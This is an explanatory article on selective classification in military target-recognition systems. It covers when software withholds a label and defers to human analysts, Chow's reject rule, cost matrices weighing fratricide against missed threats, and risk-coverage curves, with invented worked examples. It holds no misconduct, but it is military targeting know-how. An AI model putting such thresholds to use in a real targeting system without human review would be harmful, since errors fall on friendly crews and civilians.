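# Selective classification and deferral to human operators in military recognition systems

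## What it means for a recognition system to withhold a label

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses computers to locate and classify objects of military interest in sensor data. The data may come from an infrared camera on a helicopter, an imaging radar, a satellite or a sonar. The result is usually a label, such as "tank", "truck" or "friendly vehicle", attached to a position. Selective classification allows the computer to give no label when the evidence for every possible label is weak. Deferral means passing the unlabeled object to a human analyst.

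A classifier that must always give a label will label even vehicles that are half hidden, badly lit or of a type absent from its training data. A wrong label can contribute to an attack on the wrong object, or hide a real threat. Withholding labels prevents some of these errors but leaves some objects unidentified, and someone must then spend sensor or analyst time on them or accept not knowing what they are. Anyone who writes or judges a requirement for such a system therefore has to consider both the errors among the labels given and the number of objects left unlabeled.

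Recognition systems differ in how much of the work they leave to people. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, distinguishes aided target recognition, in which software annotates an image and a human observer makes the final decision, from fully automatic recognition, as in the terminal phase of a missile seeker. Such a seeker can also withhold a label, but it has no operator to defer to. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, counts most ATR systems as aided in the broader sense.

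### One object, from sensor to commander

Suppose a drone with an infrared camera passes a tree line where a tank stands under camouflage netting. The software first removes noise, steadies the picture and corrects for dead pixels. A detector then searches each frame for patches that stand out from their surroundings. One common detector, designed for radar images, compares the brightness X of a spot with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a ring of ground around it, and flags the spot when (X − μ)/σ exceeds a fixed number K. Raising K reduces false alarms but also misses more faint targets. If the detector misses the tank, no later stage can label it or withhold a label from it.

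If the detector flags the spot, the software cuts out a small image around it for the classifier, which compares that image with a library of known types and returns a score for each. The scores might be 0.48 for a tank, 0.41 for an armoured personnel carrier and 0.11 for a truck. Such scores can be read as probabilities only if they add up to 1 across all possible outcomes.

The system now either makes a declaration, which is a decision to provide a label, or does not. If the rule requires the best score to reach 0.7, a best score of 0.48 results in a non-declaration, which other authors call a rejection or an abstention. The rule and its threshold together make up the reject option. The best-known way to choose the threshold is Chow's rule, which withholds the label when the expected loss from giving the best available label exceeds the loss from withholding it.

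A system can withhold only part of a label. Target recognition programmes arrange their labels in a tree, where a T-72 is a tank and a tank is a tracked armoured vehicle, so a classifier can declare the upper levels and leave the lower ones open. In the example, tank and personnel carrier have a combined score of 0.89, so the system could declare "tracked armoured vehicle" and withhold the type. That may be enough for a commander choosing a route but far too little for one deciding on a strike.

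The case then goes to an analyst, who may not see the same data the classifier received. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of software that receives 14-bit images at 120 frames per second while the human watches 8-bit video at 30 frames per second with annotations drawn over it. A faint thermal pattern can be present in the data but invisible on the screen, so the analyst is not necessarily a better judge of a hard case than the classifier that withheld a label. The analyst may have other advantages, such as knowing what drove down the road an hour earlier.

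Finally, the commander decides what to do about the object. Rules of engagement usually require positive identification, a stated level of certainty, before anyone may treat an object as a lawful target. A machine's declaration is at most one piece of evidence for that identification.

### Counting what the system did

Testers summarise a classifier's performance in a confusion matrix, a table with the true type of each object in the rows and the reported type in the columns. The standard table has one column for each label, but a system that may withhold labels needs an extra column for the objects it leaves unlabelled. In the invented example below, a detector has passed 500 objects to a classifier whose library holds only tanks and trucks. A hundred of the objects are neither, such as buses and farm tractors. Target recognition papers call such objects "out of library". Testers call one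 a "confuser" when they include it in a trial to see whether it fools the system.

| True type | Labelled "tank" | Labelled "truck" | No declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 75 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Truck | 30 | 253 | 17 | 300 |
| Neither (out of library) | 20 | 17 | 63 | 100 |
| Total | 125 | 275 | 100 | 500 |

The declaration rate is the share of presented objects that the classifier labels, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Machine-learning researchers call this coverage. The selective error, or selective risk, is the error rate among the labeled objects. The classifier mislabels 5 + 30 + 20 + 17 = 72 objects, so the selective error is 72 of 400, or 18%.

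*Definitions and Performance Measures* defines the probability of correct classification as the number of objects correctly classified divided by the number classified. On that definition the system scores 328 of 400, or 82%. Dividing by all 500 objects the classifier received gives about 66%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who sees only the first in a sales brochure cannot tell that 100 objects went unlabelled. The same chapter lists the number of detections on which the classifier makes no decision as an optional scoring term, so two programmes may quote the same measure but count their non-declarations differently.

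A truth-normalised measure is calculated along a row and gives the share of the 100 tanks that the system labelled "tank", which is 75%. A planner needs this figure to estimate how much of an armoured unit the system will find. A report-normalised measure is calculated down a column and gives the share of the 125 "tank" labels that were right. This is only 60%, because 30 trucks and 20 other vehicles also received that label. An analyst looking at a box marked "tank" needs this second figure, which evaluators at the US Air Force Research Laboratory call the cue correct rate when operators have told the system to look for one particular type.

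The column figure depends on the base rate, the share of objects in the scene that truly belong to the class. If the number of tanks falls from 100 to 20 while the trucks and other vehicles stay the same, and the classifier treats each tank as before, it still labels 75% of them "tank", which is now 15. The 50 false "tank" labels remain, so only 15 of 65 are right, about 23%. A report-normalised figure measured on a test range full of tanks can therefore drop sharply in a district with few of them, and a requirement that quotes such a figure needs to state the mix of objects used to measure it.

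Dropping non-declarations also inflates the row figure. Of the 80 tanks that received any label, 75 received the right one, which a vendor could report as 94%. The matrix counts only the objects that the detector passed on. If the scene held 150 tanks and the detector passed on 100, the system correctly labelled only half of the tanks present. A strict detector that passes on only the clearest objects makes classification easier, which raises the declaration rate and lowers the selective error without any improvement in the classifier.

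The rows are also open to some doubt, because the "truth" in field trials is normally the opinion of image analysts, supplemented by whatever position data the testers collected. Testers must also agree beforehand how to score a military vehicle that is missing from the list, since one evaluator may count its detection as a success and another as a false alarm.

### Silence, "unknown", another look, or a person

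The "no declaration" column records that the system gave no label, but not what happened to the object next. At least four quite different things can happen to the tank under the netting.

When the system withholds a label, it can show no box at that spot. This keeps doubtful boxes from cluttering the screen, but an operator who sees no box cannot tell an empty tree line from one where the classifier was uncertain, and may assume the area is safe.

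Showing the word "unknown" at the spot avoids that confusion but makes the display busier. "Unknown" differs from "other", which a programme can place at any level of its label tree, for example to mean a main battle tank of a type that the list omits. "Other" is therefore a declaration that can be wrong about the object's class, whereas a system that reports "unknown" declares only that an object is present. The object may resemble two or more known classes (ambiguity rejection) or none of them (novelty rejection). An operator would want to know which, because a sharper picture may resolve an ambiguity but will often do little to identify a novel object.

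Sensing again means waiting for the next frame, flying round to another angle or bringing in a second sensor. Recognition software can itself command the sensor to slew, switch modes or change its exposure time. A second look takes time, during which the vehicle may drive off, and it may bring exposure to enemy fire. If second looks allow the system to label 40 of the 100 withheld objects in the table, the declaration rate rises from 80% to 88%, so a requirement has to specify whether the rate is measured before or after them.

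With deferral, the system sends the object to an analyst, together with its image and possibly the classifier's scores. Of the four responses, only deferral requires human attention for every case, and it works only as well as the analyst does under the workload. One person can easily review a hundred deferred objects in a day but not in ten minutes, and the result for any the analyst cannot reach is the same as if the system had reported nothing.

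A clause such as "the system shall reject uncertain objects" permits all four responses. Two suppliers with identical matrices could both meet it, even if one system hid the hundred objects and the other sent them to an analyst's queue.

### Where the idea comes from

The reject option began with reading machines. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow derived the optimum design for a system that recognises printed characters despite noise. It had a channel for each character, a separate rejection channel and a network to compare them. Chow derived it both by minimising the expected loss from the system's decisions and by minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. VisionBib's computer-vision bibliography, *General Character Recognition Issues*, credits the 1957 paper with introducing rejection into classification. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave a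 general relation between the error and rejection rates, which lets an engineer calculate an optimum system's error rate directly from its rejection behaviour.

Form-reading systems applied this idea by setting aside doubtful handwritten characters for a clerk to key in. This raised accuracy but lowered throughput, because the clerk had to type each rejected character. Military researchers faced the same tradeoff with harder images and operators who might be under fire. By the 1990s at the latest, target recognition research was using "unknown" and "non-declaration" as outcomes alongside the named vehicle types. Machine-learning researchers later developed their own terms for the same thing, so some papers use "coverage" and others "declaration rate".

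### Systems in service in late 2026

Ratches judged in 2011 that recognition software was reliable enough for only a few military situations. Its use has since spread widely, mostly as an aid to human operators. On some drones and US Navy aircraft, Overwatch Imaging's software works between the sensor and the crew so that operators can concentrate on decisions, as the company's chief executive told Burgess (2026) in *Overwatch Imaging’s ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*. Bedrock Ocean Exploration's autonomous underwater vehicles carry a model that classifies objects on the seafloor, and people review the results in real time, according to Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026).

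The most prominent example is the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir supplies to the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to spare analysts from watching hours of surveillance video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes the platform from the recognition models that feed it. The models find and label possible targets in drone or satellite video, and the platform draws a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. Human analysts are still responsible for validating the labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare the aircraft or weapons available to attack it, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same interface.

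Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly in 2026. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands from 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026), and by late November the Coast Guard was pursuing the system (Harper, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026). A March memo ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme of record, with steadier funding, by the end of September (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The memo placed the system under the Pentagon's chief AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office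 in November, according to Newsroom America.

Officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that such targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human validation covers the objects that the models have put a box around. The CSIS explainer gives no score below which an object is left without a box, so readers cannot work out Maven's declaration rate or what happens to the objects that the models leave unlabelled.

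## Assigning costs and deriving the threshold for withholding a label

A recognition system with a confidence threshold of 0.7 will leave a tank under netting unlabelled if its confidence in the most likely label is lower. Chow's rule derives this threshold from the cost of a wrong label and the cost of a withheld one, not from the image.

### One cost for every error

Let a wrong label cost E, whichever classes the system confuses. Let a withheld label cost R and a correct label cost nothing. If the most probable class has probability p, the label for that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p) × E. Withholding it costs R for certain. Every other label would be wrong more often, so the comparison can leave the others out. Withholding is cheaper when

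(1 − p) × E > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R/E.

The threshold depends only on R, the cost of a withheld label divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as a withheld label, the threshold is 0.9. The threshold of 0.7 suits a user for whom a withheld label costs 30% as much as an error. As R rises, the threshold falls, and eventually the system labels everything. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so withholding a label never lowers the expected cost once R reaches 0.5. With three classes, the same is true once R reaches two thirds.

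Applying the rule to each object separately also gives the lowest total cost for a mission, provided that deferring one object does not raise the cost of deferring the next. This condition does not hold when the analysts' queue is crowded.

### A separate cost for each mistake

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, observes that Chow and other early researchers usually gave all errors one cost and all rejections another. This suits printed-character recognition better than target recognition. Labelling a friendly vehicle hostile may lead to fratricide, and labelling a civilian vehicle hostile may lead to the deaths of the people inside. A hostile vehicle labelled harmless may survive to attack a convoy. Each of these errors needs its own entry in a cost matrix, whose rows are the true identities and whose columns are the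 system's possible decisions. The costs below are illustrative and relative to the cost of deferring one object to an analyst, which is set to 1.

| True identity | Labelled "hostile" | Labelled "non-hostile" | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 20 (missed threat) | 1 |
| Friendly | 100 (fratricide) | 0 | 1 |
| Civilian | 100 (civilian misidentification) | 0 | 1 |

Let p now be the probability that the object is hostile. The expected cost is 100 × (1 − p) for the hostile label, 20 × p for the non-hostile label, and 1 for deferral. The hostile label has a lower expected cost than deferral when 100 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above 0.99. The non-hostile label has a lower expected cost than deferral when 20 × p is less than 1, so p must be below 0.05. The system defers when p is between these two thresholds.

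A system that cannot defer needs only one threshold, the value of p at which the two labels have the same expected cost. Setting 100 × (1 − p) equal to 20 × p gives p = 100/120, or about 0.83. The next table compares the choices for four objects.

| Probability that the object is hostile | Cost of "hostile" | Cost of "non-hostile" | Cost of deferring | Cheapest choice | Cheapest choice without deferral |
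|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98 | 0.4 | 1 | Non-hostile | Non-hostile |
| 0.70 | 30 | 14 | 1 | Defer | Non-hostile |
| 0.90 | 10 | 18 | 1 | Defer | Hostile |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1 | Hostile | Hostile |

The second object is probably hostile, but a system that must choose a label labels it non-hostile because a false hostile label has five times the cost of a missed threat. If the system simply chose the label with the highest score, it would label the object hostile.

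Deferral helps most at the 0.83 cut-off, where either label has an expected cost of about 16.7. Everywhere else the better label has a lower expected cost, so there is no reason to defer any object once deferring costs 16.7. This limit is the product of the two error costs divided by their sum, here 2,000/120. Hu attributes it to Pietraszek, who derived it from measured classifier performance.

The matrix assigns fratricide and civilian misidentification the same cost, so the system can treat friends and civilians as one group. A user who assigned them different costs would need to know how likely each was. Suppose fratricide cost 200, the civilian error stayed at 100, and an object had a 0.992 probability of being hostile. If the remaining 0.008 were all "friendly", the expected cost of the hostile label would be 1.6 and the system would defer. If it were all "civilian", the expected cost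 would be 0.8 and the system would declare the object hostile.

All these probabilities include the base rate. A threshold of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Where half the vehicles in a district are hostile, a hostile vehicle must be 99 times as likely as a harmless one to produce the image before the system may declare the vehicle hostile. Where one vehicle in ten is hostile, the odds start at 1 to 9, so a hostile vehicle must be 891 times as likely to produce the image. A classifier that still assumes the base rate of its test range will therefore label too many vehicles hostile in a district where hostile vehicles are rarer, even with the threshold still at 0.99.

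### Delay and the shrinking deferral band

The deferral cost of 1 applies when the analyst answers immediately. Suppose each minute of waiting adds 1 to that cost. For a deferral cost of D, the upper cut-off is 1 − D/100 and the lower cut-off is D/20.

| Expected wait (minutes) | Deferral cost | Non-hostile below | Hostile above | Width of deferral band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
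| 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 15.7 | 16.7 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |

Only the remaining wait matters, because time already spent in the queue is lost whatever the system does next. The band can still narrow while a single object waits if each further minute of delay does more harm than the last, as it might when a vehicle approaches a checkpoint. Machine-learning researchers allow for such differences by letting the rejection cost depend on the case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes this cost as c(x), where x is the input.

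The cost of delay may also depend on the object. Little is lost if a lorry carrying vegetables waits while an analyst checks its image, but a missile launcher may fire in the meantime. Hu's version of the rule allows separate deferral costs for hostile and non-hostile objects. If these are 10 and 1, the cut-offs become 0.09 and 0.91, compared with 0.50 and 0.90 when deferral costs 10 for every object. With these more realistic costs, most doubtful objects still go to the analyst, although the upper cut-off remains well below 0.99.

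That fall in the upper cut-off is uncomfortable because, in the table, a queue of 14 minutes leads the system to label an object hostile when there is almost a 15% chance that it is friendly or civilian. The arithmetic is sound if the costs are right and someone must act on the label immediately. If nobody has to, a user may prefer to keep the upper cut-off at 0.99 however long the queue grows and accept the extra delay, which in effect gives delay a lower cost than the table does.

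### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections only if the probabilities are exact. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* notes that they are difficult to estimate well, especially with deep neural networks. Overconfidence is especially harmful near a strict cut-off. If the classifier reports 0.99 for a group of objects and only 98% of them are hostile, the expected cost of each hostile label is 2 instead of 1. The same one-point error at 0.50 has no effect, because the system defers the object either way.

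*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the rule requires only knowing which side of each threshold an object falls on. If deferral is assigned 0.2 of the cost of an error, the system labels the object whether the probability of the best label is 0.88 or 0.96, since both exceed 0.8. A method can therefore learn to sort objects into the three groups without estimating every probability accurately.

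Errors in the probabilities may also differ from class to class, and then no single threshold works. Suppose a classifier overstates the probability of a tank by 0.1 near the threshold and understates that of a truck by the same amount. If the user wants labels with a true probability of at least 0.7, the right thresholds for the reported scores are 0.8 for tanks and 0.6 for trucks. A common threshold of 0.7 accepts some tank labels that fall short of the user's requirement and withholds some truck labels that meet it. Raising or lowering the common threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

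Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, made this argument with two overlapping bell-shaped classes and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The system finds the most probable class as before, then compares that class's score with its threshold. For any chosen rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold, because setting them all to the same value reproduces Chow's rule. Accuracy improves when the classes have different errors.

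The three researchers' algorithm starts with thresholds so low that the system rejects nothing. It then tries raising each threshold in small steps and keeps the change that raises accuracy the most per additional rejection. It stops when no change helps or when the rejection rate would exceed the user's limit. The search may miss the best combination of thresholds.

Fumera and colleagues tested the method on images of farmland near Feltwell in England, which combined six optical bands with nine radar channels. They used 10,944 pixels from five classes, such as sugar beet and bare soil, and two types of classifier. At rejection rates up to 20%, class thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule with both classifiers. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a data set more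 closely than one, so the measured advantage is probably too large. The experiment also counted all errors equally. A programme that adopted the method for targets would have to minimise expected cost instead of the error rate, and choose the thresholds on data kept out of the final test.

Later work also uses separate thresholds. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) learns one for each class by requiring that the results inside the rejected region look random, so the user doesn't have to supply a rejection cost. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, instead takes the two cut-offs from a measured receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of true positives against the share of false positives as the threshold changes. The costs and base rates fix the slopes of two lines, and the points where those lines touch the outer edge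 of the curve give the cut-offs. The scores need only rank the objects in a sensible order. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects this method with a generalised form of Chow's rule.

Some recent methods apply the threshold to a ratio of two probability distributions instead of to a class probability. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that for any rejection cost, some threshold on the ratio gives the same decisions as Chow's rule. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for deferral to experts. Even with better estimation, someone must still supply the cost.

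### Can anyone put honest numbers on these costs?

Many people will accept the arithmetic but object to the assigned costs, because the lives of a friendly crew, a missed missile launcher and five minutes of an analyst's time have no common unit. Assigning one of them a cost of 100 can make a moral judgement look like a measurement. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) acknowledges that a rejection cost is hard to define when its physical unit differs from that of the error costs.

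Users can avoid assigning a cost to rejection by setting a limit instead. In the bounded-improvement model, which Pietraszek introduced in 2005, the user sets the lowest acceptable accuracy among declared objects, and the system labels as many objects as it can while meeting that limit. Pietraszek's bounded-abstention model limits the share of objects that the system may leave unlabelled. *MOBA* (2019) notes that this model still requires the costs of the different errors, though not the cost of a rejection.

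A limit still leads to thresholds, and thresholds imply costs. If deferral costs the same for every object, deferring those with a probability between 0.05 and 0.99 of being hostile implies that a false hostile label costs as much as 100 deferrals and a missed threat as much as 20. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for calculating these "equivalent" costs from thresholds. The calculation can alert a commander to a tradeoff that nobody intended. However, Hu proves that only two independent numbers govern the behaviour of a two-class system with a reject option, so the calculation cannot recover the costs the designers had in mind.

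For example, suppose deferral costs 2 for hostile objects and 1 for the rest. If a false hostile label costs 199 and a missed threat costs 21, the cut-offs are exactly 0.05 and 0.99. The cut-offs are the same if deferral costs 1 for hostile objects and 2 for the rest, a false hostile label costs 101, and a missed threat costs 39. The two systems would therefore treat every object identically, even though a false hostile label is more than nine times as bad as a missed threat in the first case and less than three times as bad in the second.

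In elicitation, the structured questioning of people whose judgement goes into a model, an analyst can ask about trade-offs instead of asking for costs directly. For example, the analyst can ask an officer how many needless deferrals they would accept to prevent one friend or civilian from being labelled hostile, and how many to prevent one missed threat. Answers of 100 and 20 produce the matrix above, and they imply that one false hostile label is as bad as five missed threats. An officer who finds that comparison unacceptable has to revise one of the answers. Bassham, Bauer and Miller (2006), in *Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation Using Decision Analysis Techniques*, use decision analysis to include both the evaluator's and the warfighter's perspectives, arguing that existing evaluations did not necessarily deliver the better classifier to its users.

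It also helps to separate the harm from the chance that a label causes it. If a strike on a friendly vehicle costs 1,000 and analysts catch nine out of ten false hostile labels before anyone fires, a false hostile label costs 100 on average. In a missile seeker whose labels nobody checks, the same mistake costs 1,000, and the hostile cut-off rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The harm is a matter of judgement, but testers can measure the share of false labels that analysts catch. They can also measure how often analysts wrongly clear or condemn a deferred object, since these errors add to the cost of deferral.

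Sensitivity analysis shows how much a disputed number matters. Here are the results of doubling each cost in the example.

| Change | Non-hostile below | Hostile above | Deferral stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.05 | 0.99 | 16.7 |
| False hostile label costs 200 | 0.05 | 0.995 | 18.2 |
| Missed threat costs 40 | 0.025 | 0.99 | 28.6 |
| Deferral costs 2 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 16.7 |

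Changing the cost of either error moves only one cut-off, while changing the deferral cost moves both. The last column depends mostly on the cost of a missed threat. However high the cost of fratricide, deferral stops being worthwhile before its own cost reaches that of a missed threat, because the system can always avoid fratricide by labelling everything non-hostile. Raising the cost of fratricide from 100 to 200 affects only objects whose probability of being hostile is between 0.99 and 0.995, and a tester can count how many of those a typical mission produces.

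The change can be much larger in other settings. Tortorella tried seven sets of costs on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes from the records of 768 patients, with the rejection cost fixed at 12.5. In four of the sets, the benefits of a correct diagnosis were at least as large as the costs of a wrong one, and rejection was never worthwhile. When the error costs were twice the benefits, the network rejected scores between 0.20 and 0.25. When they were eight times the benefits, it rejected scores between 0.10 and 0.90, which covered 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones. The test set was small, so the percentages are rough, but a user unsure which of the last two sets of costs applied would not know whether to expect few referrals or many.

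Kim (2008), in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, was more sceptical about using costs to set thresholds. The study simulated a battlefield as a grid of 100 or 1,000 cells, with 5 or 40 enemy objects and 5 or 40 friendly ones. A detector searched each cell, and a classifier labelled whatever the detector found as enemy or friend. Kim tried 10,000 combinations of detector and classifier thresholds to find the one with the lowest cost and the one with the highest accuracy. The cost was a weighted sum of errors, less a credit for enemies correctly labelled, and the intended weight for fratricide was 1 or 5. Kim recommended aiming for accuracy because the lowest cost typically occurred near the highest accuracy and the cost approach was "very subjective depending on the decision maker and battlefield situation".

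The results support the second part of that judgement. The cost of a single pair of thresholds ranged from about 15 to more than 1,400 across fratricide weights from 2 to 40 and the five new battlefields that Kim used to check the winning thresholds. The results give less support to using accuracy as a substitute. With the weaker of two sets of sensors, the thresholds chosen for accuracy gave costs 12% higher than those chosen for cost on the middle battlefield and 37% higher on the largest. They were also slightly less accurate on average, at 92.4% against 93.1%.

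The two objectives gave similar answers largely because of Kim's weights. Most errors had a weight of 1, so the cost was close to a simple count of mistakes, and false alarms in cells with neither friend nor enemy made up about half of the lowest cost with the weaker sensors. Kim placed civilians in those cells too, so labelling a civilian as an enemy counted no more than labelling empty ground as one. The code printed with the thesis also applies the higher weight to enemies labelled as friends, although, according to the text, Kim meant it for friends labelled as enemies. The lowest cost that Kim reports, 39.8, matches the code; putting the weight on fratricide would have given about 42.6. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a commander who fears fratricide far more than other errors.

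Kim's simulation also had to label every cell, so it could not account for the cost of delay. Laine and Bauer, whose earlier work Kim builds on, allow non-declarations and limit the rates of errors and non-declarations instead of assigning explicit costs. Maximising accuracy implicitly treats all errors as equally bad. In the two-class example, this would put the cut-off for a forced label at 0.5 instead of 0.83, and a vehicle with a 0.7 probability of being hostile would be labelled hostile.

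If people still disagree about a cost after questioning and sensitivity analysis, there may be too little test data to distinguish their positions. If one officer sets the cost of a false hostile label at 100 times that of withholding a label, and another sets it at 1,000 times, their cut-offs are 0.99 and 0.999. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 objects above a cut-off are harmless, a tester needs about 300 such objects with no errors. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are harmless takes about 3,000. A programme with only 300 therefore cannot show that its system meets the second officer's standard.

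## Choosing an operating point on the risk-coverage curve

Chow's rule gives a sound threshold only if people agree on the costs and the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A programme that lacks either can instead measure how many errors the system makes at each possible threshold and choose one from the results. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the usual definitions. A classifier picks a label for each object x, and a confidence score κ(x) ranks the objects. For a threshold θ, let g(x) be 1 if κ(x) is at least θ, so that the system gives the label, and 0 otherwise. Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

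coverage = E[g(x)] and selective risk = E[ℓ(x) × g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E means the average over all the objects the system will meet. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as θ moves from the highest score to the lowest.

### Building the curve

Testers estimate the curve using objects of known identity that the developers kept out of training. They run the classifier on all of them, sort them by score, and count the errors above each possible cutoff. The twenty objects below are invented, and "launcher" means a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

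| Rank | Score | True type | Label | Errors so far | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Tank | Tank | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | Truck | Truck | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | Truck | Truck | 0 | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.96 | Launcher | Truck | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.95 | Tank | Tank | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.93 | Truck | Truck | 1 | 30% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.92 | Truck | Truck | 1 | 35% | 14% |
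| 8 | 0.90 | Tank | Tank | 1 | 40% | 13% |
| 9 | 0.88 | Truck | Truck | 1 | 45% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.85 | Tank | Tank | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.81 | Truck | Truck | 1 | 55% | 9% |
| 12 | 0.78 | Tank | Truck | 2 | 60% | 17% |
| 13 | 0.74 | Launcher | Launcher | 2 | 65% | 15% |
| 14 | 0.70 | Truck | Truck | 2 | 70% | 14% |
| 15 | 0.66 | Launcher | Truck | 3 | 75% | 20% |
| 16 | 0.61 | Launcher | Launcher | 3 | 80% | 19% |
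| 17 | 0.57 | Tank | Tank | 3 | 85% | 18% |
| 18 | 0.52 | Truck | Tank | 4 | 90% | 22% |
| 19 | 0.47 | Tank | Tank | 4 | 95% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.41 | Tank | Truck | 5 | 100% | 25% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the system labels 14 objects and gets 2 wrong, and at 0.8 it labels 11 and gets 1 wrong. A programme that can tolerate 10% error would choose 0.8. If analysts can review only 30% of the objects, the programme instead sets coverage at 70%, which gives a threshold of 0.7. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls this step coverage-calibration.

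A stricter threshold can increase the error rate among the labels the system keeps. Moving it from 0.81 to 0.96 raises the selective error from 9% to 25%, because it removes seven correct labels and keeps the wrong one in row 4. With twenty objects, a single error moves the curve by several percentage points, so a usable curve needs at least hundreds of objects.

### The best curve a classifier could have

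The classifier labels 15 of the 20 objects correctly. A perfect confidence score would rank those 15 first, so the selective error would stay at zero up to 75% coverage and then climb to 25% at full coverage. In general, if a classifier is right on a share p of all objects, its accuracy at coverage c cannot exceed p/c, whatever score it uses. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, recommend checking this limit before working on confidence scores. For example, 95% accuracy at 90% coverage requires a classifier that is right on at least 85.5% of all objects. If the classifier is less accurate than that, the supplier has to improve it or the buyer has to relax the requirement.

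Objects outside the library lower the limit further, because every label the system gives them is wrong. If a fifth of the objects are out of library, even a classifier that correctly identifies all the others has p = 0.8 and can reach 95% accuracy only at coverage of 84% or less.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the distance between the ideal and measured curves the selective classification gap, and they prove that five sources of error together set an upper limit on it. In the table, the gap is 9 points at 55% coverage and about 6 points at 90%.

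Some of the gap comes from objects that no classifier could identify from the available data, as when a tank and a truck under camouflage netting look the same in a thermal image. Some comes from a model too simple to use the data it has. Ranking error arises when the score ranks wrong labels above right ones, as in row 4. Statistical noise comes from testing on a limited number of objects, and halving it takes four times as many objects. The rest comes from imperfect training and any difference between the training data and the data the system meets later.

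Their experiments, mostly on public photograph collections, support this account. Larger networks had smaller gaps, and images that human annotators disagreed on had larger ones. The gap also widened when the researchers corrupted the images or tested a cancer detector on scans from a different hospital. They could measure each source of the gap, but the sources interact, since a larger network often also ranks its own errors better. The analysis also treats every error as equally serious, so a programme with a cost matrix like the one for hostile and friendly vehicles can use it only as a rough guide.

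### Scores for ranking the objects

Most neural networks end in a softmax layer, which turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The most common confidence score is the highest of these numbers. Another is the margin, the difference between the highest two. A third is entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread across the classes and is lowest when one class has nearly all of it.

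These scores can rank objects differently. Suppose one object has outputs of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11 and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The highest output is the same for both. The margin is 0.07 for the first object and 0.22 for the second, so a margin rule would label the second object sooner. Entropy is 0.96 for the first and 1.05 for the second, so an entropy rule would label the first sooner.

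Other scores require more computing. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their outputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes how to get a similar signal from a single training run by combining the predictions of versions of the network saved along the way, which takes less computing than an ensemble. Methods such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers change the network or its training objective so that it learns to label inputs and to withhold labels at the same time.

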